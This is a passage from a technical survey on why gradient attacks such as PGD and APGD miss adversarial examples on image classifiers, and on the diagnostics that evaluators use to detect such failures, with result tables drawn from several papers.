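where pᵢ is the probability of class i. Suppose the true class leads the only serious competitor by 20 logits. The competitor's probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which a 32-bit number can store. But the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1, so the first term disappears and the attack receives only half of the gradient. When the lead exceeds about 100 logits, the competitor's probability also rounds to zero (underflow), and no gradient remains.

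Yu and Xu divide the logits by the gap Δ between the two highest before computing cross-entropy. They treat Δ as a constant when taking the gradient. Yu and colleagues later replaced the resulting gap of 1 with a value t that they recalculate at each step to minimize a bound on the relative error:

$$L = \text{cross-entropy}\left(\frac{t\,z}{\Delta},\, y\right)$$

On one CIFAR-10 network, switching to the new loss in an otherwise identical 100-step attack reduced accuracy from 79.12% to 40.12%. Croce and Hein had found that nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero on a network trained by the same method, and that dividing the logits by a constant made PGD effective again. Numerical error was clearly responsible for PGD's failure on that network.

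On the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255, the new loss lowered accuracy by 0.64 to 3.19 points. Rounding is a less convincing explanation for these reductions. The margin loss contains no exponentials, so it cannot underflow in this way, yet it left 53.94% accuracy on the TRADES network, compared with 55.21% for cross-entropy and 53.27% for the new loss. Recalculating t at each step instead of fixing it at 1 improved the result by at most 0.19 points on these networks.

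Rescaling also changes the relative weight of the wrong classes. With logits of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 0.5 for frog, ordinary cross-entropy gives dog 7.4 times the weight of frog. Dividing the logits by 1.5, the gap between cat and dog, reduces that ratio to 3.8. When the gap is below 1, division instead concentrates the weight on the leading wrong class. The new loss can therefore change the direction of the attack even without rounding errors. Running ordinary cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would help to separate the effect of rounding from the effect of reweighting.

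On five MNIST networks, the new loss changed accuracy under PGD only slightly, from an increase of 0.01 points to a decrease of 0.29. Accuracy under AutoAttack was up to 3.66 points lower than under PGD with the new loss, so numerical error explains little of what PGD misses on these networks.

### Which failures count as masking

Numerical failures count as masking under Athalye and colleagues' definition. Oscillation, too few steps, a bad starting point and targeting a class the attack cannot reach are not masking in the narrow sense, because they can all occur with exact gradients. The kinks in ReLU networks are a borderline case. Lee and Chandrakasan classify their effect as gradient shattering, but a ReLU's gradient is correct everywhere except at the kink. The failure is masking only if the attack crosses so many kinks in one step that the gradient is useless over that distance.

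### How large the effects are

The first five rows of the table concern the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and the others use different networks.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy before and after | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step of ε/4 instead of 2ε | 46.46% → 44.83% | Nothing |
| Momentum | 44.83% → 44.81% | Nothing |
| APGD's step rule | 44.81% → 44.56% | Return to the best image after each halving |
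| Five APGD runs instead of one | 44.75% → 44.56% | Nothing |
| ODI starts | 46.06% → 44.45% | Two fewer PGD steps, to keep the cost equal |
| Conjugate directions, MMA network | 50.33% → 44.23% | No momentum |
| Repairs by Lee and Chandrakasan | 65.58% → 64.82% | Several changes in sequence |
| Rescaled cross-entropy, TRADES network | 55.21% → 53.27% | Weights of the wrong classes |

The gains from these changes cannot simply be summed, because different changes can find the same adversarial examples. On versions of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the best results with ODI, targeted losses and AutoAttack are all between 44.00% and 44.05%. The largest gains from changing the starting point or direction seem to come from reaching a different part of the box or a different wrong class. Once the step size is reasonable, refining the gradient ascent from the same starting point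 adds little on this network.

### Different implementations of the same attack

An attack's name does not determine all of these settings. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, mostly with their default settings. They limited each implementation to a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

The score measures how close an attack comes to the smallest successful perturbation found by any tested attack. It combines results over a range of budgets, and 100% means the attack always matched the best result. The scores average over several networks, including undefended ones, and are not robust accuracies.

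For per-pixel budgets on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 97.5%, while the version in the ART library scored 77.5%. When the budget limited the sum of all pixel changes, the scores were 90.9% and 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the default number of random starts, which was one in the original and five in ART. Restarts help when computation is plentiful, but here the additional starts used up the allowed computation before the attack could try smaller perturbations.

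On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 39.1% for per-pixel budgets, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy by default, and AdvLib used DLR. The loss may not explain the whole difference, because APGD was about one point stronger with cross-entropy than with untargeted DLR on the adversarially trained ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested.

Cinà and colleagues also note that none of their top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size. The attacks differ in other ways too, so this does not isolate the effect of step size. For per-pixel budgets on CIFAR-10, AdvLib's PGD scored 93.2%, well above ART's version of the more sophisticated APGD.

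## Loss change and other diagnostics

An evaluator cannot try every loss, step rule and starting point on a new network, and an exact solver rarely finishes on a large one. Evaluators therefore check the attack's record, and a few extra runs that take little compute, for signs that the attack may have failed. The simplest sign is the loss change, the amount by which an attack raises the loss.

### Measuring loss change

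Let L₀ be the loss at the start of an attack and L_t the loss after t steps. The loss change is L_T − L₀ over an attack of T steps and L_{t+1} − L_t over a single step. An evaluator can also repeat the attack with more steps or a larger budget and record how much higher the final loss is.

A loss change near zero over the whole run suggests that the attack made little or no progress. The gradient may be zero or random, or the code may have a bug. Or the loss may really be constant throughout the box, as it is for the networks that Troxell and colleagues built to be robust. Cross-entropy can also stay near zero while an attack makes a lot of progress. Suppose the true class's logit in a two-class network is 20 higher than the other logit, and an attack reduces this difference to 10. The attack is halfway to a misclassification, but the cross-entropy has only risen from about 0.000000002 to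 0.00005.

If the loss rises and then levels off, more steps of the same attack are unlikely to help. The attack may have reached the highest loss in the box or a lower peak, and the stationarity measure c is zero in both cases. It may also be oscillating, as in the one-pixel example with a step of 4, where it alternates between margins of −2.5 and −0.5. The oscillation would be visible in a plot of the loss at every step but not in a plot of the best loss so far, which would be flat. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends plotting the loss at each step for a single input and trying a smaller step if the loss often falls.

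A loss that is still rising at the last step suggests that the attack stopped too early. A steady rise also suggests that the gradient stays accurate over the length of a step, at least along the attack's path. However, a steady rise does not show that the path leads to an adversarial example. On the two-pixel network, the margin rises steadily while PGD moves away from every adversarial example.

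Comparing an attack's results at two budgets can prove that it missed a point with higher loss. The box for the smaller budget lies inside the box for the larger one, so the highest loss in the box cannot fall as the budget grows. If the attack's final loss does fall, the point it found at the smaller budget has a higher loss than the one it found at the larger budget, and the attack could have reached it at both. The network does not necessarily misclassify that point.

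### What cross-entropy reveals about the label

Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true class. If the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, p is more than one half, so no other class can have a higher probability and the network is correct. If the loss is above ln C, where C is the number of classes, p is less than 1/C. The other classes then average more than 1/C each, so at least one has a higher probability than the true class and the network is wrong.

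When the loss is between these two values, the network's prediction may be right or wrong. This uncertain range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 with ten classes and from 0.69 to 6.91 with a thousand. With two classes the thresholds coincide, so the loss determines whether the prediction is correct.

Suppose an attack perturbs two images from a ten-class problem, each with a starting loss of 0.10. On the first perturbed image, the network gives the true class a probability of 0.30 and each of the other nine about 0.078, so it is still correct, with a loss of 1.20. On the second, it gives the true class 0.45 and one rival 0.46, so it is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. The loss change is therefore 1.10 on the image where the attack failed and 0.70 on the one where it succeeded.

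*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example showing that no narrower range would be safe. If a network gives the true class a probability slightly above 1/C and divides the rest almost evenly among the other classes, its prediction is correct but its loss is just below ln C. If it instead gives the true class slightly less than 1/2 and a single other class slightly more than 1/2, its prediction is wrong but its loss is just above ln 2.

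Robey and colleagues propose maximizing the margin for each wrong class separately, much as MultiTargeted does. The sign of the true maximum would show whether the image is robust, but gradient ascent may not reach it. An attack's final margin therefore shows whether the network misclassifies the returned image, but not how large the margin is elsewhere in the box.

Averages are even harder to interpret. Suppose the mean loss over a set of ten-class images is 0.39. If every image has a loss of 0.39, the network classifies all of them correctly. If nine in ten have a loss of 0.10 and the rest have a loss of 3.0, it misclassifies a tenth of them. Since every misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, we can conclude only that the network is wrong on at most 0.39/0.69, or 56%, of the images.

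### A study of PGD trajectories

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) asked whether the course of an attack reveals how robust a network is. The study used three copies of a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST. One was trained ordinarily, and the other two were trained adversarially with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For each network, Durgule ran 20-step PGD from one random start on 3,000 correctly classified test images and recorded the cross-entropy at each step, the cosine similarity between successive gradients, and the number of steps until the network first misclassified the image. Robust accuracy came from a separate attack with three restarts.

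| Training | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The average losses of the two adversarially trained networks followed similar curves and ended at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differed by almost 60 points. Durgule concludes from this that the average loss does not reliably distinguish strong networks from weak ones.

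This comparison mixes two budgets. Durgule recorded the losses at 0.1, where the robust accuracies are only 2.3 points apart, so similar losses should be expected. The study also recorded trajectories at 0.2 but does not report their losses. With three restarts at that budget, PGD fooled the network trained at 0.1 on about 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Each image that fooled the network must have a loss of at least ln 2, so the average is 0.6 or more, well above both reported figures. The two loss curves might therefore have separated clearly at the larger budget.

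The gradient measurements differed, although the paper's abstract calls them similar. At the first step, the average similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 was more robust at both budgets even though its gradients turned more sharply, so a stable gradient direction is not a measure of robustness.

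Durgule found that the number of steps to failure separated the networks best. The ordinary network usually failed after the first step, while many images survived all 20 steps on the network trained at 0.2. This separation partly follows from the definition of robust accuracy, which is the share of images that survive every step of that run. The difference between the two adversarially trained networks can't be as large as their accuracies at 0.2 suggest, because at a budget of 0.1, about 85% and 89% of their correctly classified images survived even the attack with three restarts.

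The broader warning against inferring robustness from a loss curve still holds, because PGD produces identical curves on the two-pixel network and its robust counterpart. But Durgule's experiment cannot test whether any of these measurements can be used to detect a search failure, because its robust accuracies also come from PGD.

### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned several warning signs into automatic tests, each with a suggested repair.

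| Indicator | When it triggers | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | Replace the faulty component with a smooth substitute when computing gradients |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 | Average the loss over random draws |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that is not one | Return the best image found |
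| Incomplete optimization | At least 1% of the improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a substitute model but not the real one | Attack a loss that includes every part of the defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

The fourth indicator is a form of loss change. If L̂_t is the best loss the attack has found after t steps, it computes

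$$D = \frac{\hat L_T - \hat L_{T-10}}{\hat L_T - \hat L_0}$$

and triggers if D is at least 0.01. For an attack with only ten steps, the last ten steps are the whole run, so D is 1 whenever the loss has improved at all.

An evaluator checks the first two indicators on a few images before running the full attack, because masking would make the rest of the evaluation useless. The evaluator can check the next three using only the record of the attack. If the attack still fails and none of them has triggered, the evaluator runs an attack without a limit on a few images.

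Pintor and colleagues tried this on 100 test images for each of seven defences, most of which other researchers had already broken. At least one indicator triggered for every defence. Accuracy ranged from 32% to 95% before the repairs and from 0% to 9% after them. Defensive distillation, for instance, had produced a network so confident that its gradients were numerically unusable. Computing the loss from the logits instead of the probabilities lowered its accuracy from 95% to 1%. An ensemble of networks had 48% accuracy after ten steps of PGD and 0% after a hundred.

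Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular attack libraries had a programming fault that caused silent success. The code returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the network. On one defence, this discarded a valid adversarial example for 23% of the images.

The indicators are less informative about adversarially trained networks. No indicator triggered on the one in the main comparison, which kept 48% accuracy under 100-step PGD, but Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack might still lower such a figure. The sample was also too small to reveal modest miss rates. For example, AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues by 0.7 points more than a single APGD run does, and that difference would be less than one image in a hundred.

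In the two-pixel network, PGD misses adversarial examples within the original budget, and none of the six indicators detects the failure. The network's gradients exist, its loss is stable near the original image, and 20-step PGD settles long before the last step. The attack uses no substitute model and finds no adversarial example along the way. If the limit on each pixel is raised from 1 to 2, PGD reaches (2, −2), where the margin is 0.4, so the unconstrained attack succeeds.

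The indicator for incomplete optimization does not flag the one-pixel example, because it tracks the best loss found so far, which stops improving after two steps. An unconstrained attack with the same step size of 4 would also fail, which would trigger the last indicator. But the suggested fix, using a different loss, would not correct the step size, which is the actual problem.

Pintor and colleagues also attacked six published robust networks with APGD, using both cross-entropy and DLR losses. On every network, the attack failed on some of the ten images they tested with no limit on perturbation size. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. Each failure is certainly a search failure, because without a limit the allowed images include some of every class. But an unlimited attack searches a different part of the loss surface from one limited to 8/255, so its failures do not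 show how many adversarial examples the limited attack missed.

A count on ten images is a poor guide to how much an attack overestimates accuracy. The MMA network triggered the indicator on only two of ten images, the lowest rate of the six networks. Yet on an MMA network, untargeted APGD left accuracy more than eight points higher than targeted APGD did.

### Larger budgets

Many papers that propose a defence include a short list of checks for gradient masking, most of which appear in the guidelines by Carlini and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect some completely ineffective defences to pass every check.

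One of these checks raises the budget until the attack succeeds on every image. With a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. An attack that leaves accuracy above chance at this budget is faulty.

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, for example, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained undefended networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, then ran APGD on 1,000 correctly classified images per network. Because there are only two classes, their version of DLR reduces to the margin. The table shows the remaining accuracy at each budget.

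| Network and loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, margin | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On VGG-16, the cross-entropy attack succeeded on every image at 64/255. Those adversarial examples are also allowed at 255/255, so in all 453 failures at that budget, an adversarial example existed and the attack didn't find it. On ResNet-20, the attack failed at the largest budget on at least 476 images for which it had found adversarial examples at the smallest. The cause was the kind of rounding error in cross-entropy that Yu and Xu describe, which is gradient masking in the narrow sense. One image, for instance, had logits of 49.2 and −48.6.

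Passing this check is much weaker evidence. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports that PGD succeeded on every image at large budgets and takes this as a sign that the attack converges correctly. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) treats a fall in accuracy as the budget grows from 2/255 to 64/255 as evidence against obfuscated gradients. Both results make severe masking unlikely. But a large box usually contains so many adversarial examples that an attack can reach one even if it climbs in a poor direction, so an attack that succeeds at large budgets can still miss adversarial examples at 8/255.

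### More steps and restarts

Carlini and colleagues also advise doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. They note that attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but that an attack on one defence needed a million.

Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) applied this check to a CIFAR-10 network in *MemLoss*. Their method adds a loss term to TRADES that reuses perturbed images from the previous epoch. Accuracy was 52.23% under 40 steps of PGD, 52.13% under 200, and 52.10% under both 500 and 1,000. Raising the number of restarts from 1 to 20 lowered accuracy from 52.23% to 51.82%. Mahdi and colleagues conclude that the attack is close to fully effective and that the network does not obfuscate its gradients.

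The plateau shows that this attack has converged, but a different attack can still succeed where this one fails. Mahdi and colleagues' main results show how much the choice of attack matters. They trained the networks for 70 epochs instead of 50, and PGD in the table uses 40 steps and five restarts.

| Training method | PGD | PGD on the margin | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 48.17% | 48.36% | 45.83% |
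| TRADES | 51.72% | 49.90% | 48.84% |
| MART | 52.71% | 48.84% | 47.22% |
| MemLoss with TRADES | 52.97% | 50.89% | 49.79% |

For the MemLoss network, changing the loss lowered accuracy by 2.08 points and AutoAttack lowered it by 3.18. For the version with shorter training, using 25 times as many attack steps lowered accuracy by only 0.13 points. The two versions have different weights, so these figures can't be subtracted from one another, but the first two drops are clearly much larger.

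PGD also ranks the defences incorrectly. MART looks about a percentage point more robust than TRADES under PGD, but is 1.6 points less robust under AutoAttack. An evaluator who checked only for a plateau would miss this.

### Gradient-free and one-step attacks

An attacker who knows the gradients should do at least as well as one who does not. If a gradient-free attack finds more adversarial examples than a gradient attack, Carlini and colleagues consider this strong evidence of masking. They recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because a gradient-free attack can be weaker on average and still succeed on images where the gradient attack failed. RobustBench flags an evaluation if the model's accuracy is lower under Square, a gradient-free attack, than under the gradient attacks.

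*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses this check on a defence with random components. Square left 81.81% accuracy and a version of AutoAttack for random defences left 76.63%, which the paper describes as the expected order when gradients are informative. (The standard version of AutoAttack could not produce the opposite order, because Square is one of its parts.)

In Croce and Hein's results, this check would catch some of APGD's failures but not all of them. Square beat a single cross-entropy run of APGD on the feature scattering and adversarial interpolation networks, where APGD had missed the most adversarial examples. APGD also missed some on the TRADES network and Uesato and colleagues' network, but Square was weaker than APGD there, so both networks would pass the check.

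A failed check does not always mean masking in the narrow sense either. Square also beat APGD on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, probably because of the network's threshold filters.

Comparing PGD with one-step attacks such as FGSM mainly tests the PGD code. PGD can take many small steps, so if FGSM succeeds more often, PGD probably has a bug or a bad step size. The adversarial interpolation network in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* passes this check, even though PGD misses many adversarial examples on it.

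### Testing the gradient directly

An evaluator can also check whether the gradient is correct. For a direction v and a small distance η, the slope predicted by the gradient should agree with the measured one:

$$\langle v, \nabla_x L(x) \rangle \approx \frac{L(x + \eta v) - L(x - \eta v)}{2\eta}$$

*DRIFT* (2025) uses this test on an ImageNet network with a defence that randomly transforms its inputs. It compares the two slopes in ten random directions per image, at distances of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The slopes typically differed by 0.001 to 0.01, while the gradients had a median length of 1.67. *DRIFT* presents this as evidence that the gradients are informative and not masked.

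The test is good at finding missing or incorrect gradients, but it covers only very short distances. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a PGD step that moves every pixel by 1/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.5, which is 150 times the largest distance in the test. A gradient could therefore pass the test and still be useless over a full PGD step. The two-pixel network would also pass, because its two slopes agree exactly.

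### An audit that passed every check

*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (Friedewald, Alla and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these checks in an audit of a small quantum classifier. The classifier detects tampering with measurements from a simulated power grid, so the results don't show how common misses are on image networks, but the logic of the checks is the same.

Friedewald and colleagues tested one example in each of 50 evaluations, which covered five versions of the model and ten random seeds. Each example had to meet four conditions:

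- PGD with a very large budget fools the classifier.
- The gradient-free attack SPSA does not reach a higher loss than PGD.
- The reported loss does not fall as the budget grows.
- PGD reaches a higher loss than a random perturbation.

All 50 evaluations passed. But when Friedewald and colleagues compared the separate PGD runs at each budget, the loss rose consistently with the budget in only 35 of 40 distinct cases. In the other five, PGD reached a lower loss at some larger budget than at a smaller one, which proves that it had missed a better point.

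The third check could not detect this because the reported loss always keeps the best perturbation from any smaller budget, so the check always passes. This is the right way to report an attack's result, since those perturbations remain valid at the larger budget. Friedewald and colleagues kept the separate runs so that such failures would remain visible. They do not say that the five misses changed any predicted label. The attack had only ten steps and no random restarts, so a longer search might have avoided the misses.

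### What each diagnostic detects and misses

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds no single procedure for detecting gradient masking that covers deterministic models, random models, multimodal systems and AI agents. The table lists the diagnostics separately, including three introduced in other experiments: the stationarity measure, the gradient imbalance ratio and the active test with planted examples.

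| Diagnostic | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss change over the whole run | Zero gradients and attacks that never got going | A wrong peak, or progress too small to show in cross-entropy |
| Loss change in the last steps | Too few steps | A wrong peak, or oscillation if only the best loss is plotted |
| Separate runs at growing budgets | A certain miss, if the loss falls or accuracy rises | Misses that leave the trend intact |
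| Margin at the end of the attack | Whether the returned image is an adversarial example | Adversarial examples elsewhere in the box |
| Similarity of successive gradients | Sharp turns along the attack's path | Anything away from the path |
| Steps to failure | How quickly an attack succeeds | Whether the surviving images are robust |
| Loss at random points near the image | Random or very noisy outputs | Smooth surfaces that lead the wrong way |
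| Finite differences | Missing or incorrect gradients | Gradients that are accurate only over very short distances |
| Unlimited budget | Severe masking and broken attacks | Misses at the usual budget |
| More steps | An attack that has not converged | Adversarial examples that need a different loss or start |
| More restarts | Peaks that depend on the starting point | Regions that random starts almost never reach |
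| Gradient-free attacks | Severe masking and some uninformative gradients | Misses that both kinds of attack share |
| One-step attacks | Bugs and bad step sizes in PGD | Misses that FGSM and PGD share |
| Stationarity measure | An attack that has not settled | A wrong peak |
| Gradient imbalance ratio | One logit dominating the gradient at the original image | Imbalance later in the attack, and the number of misses |
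| Active test | An attack too weak to find a planted example | Misses that depend on the original last layer |
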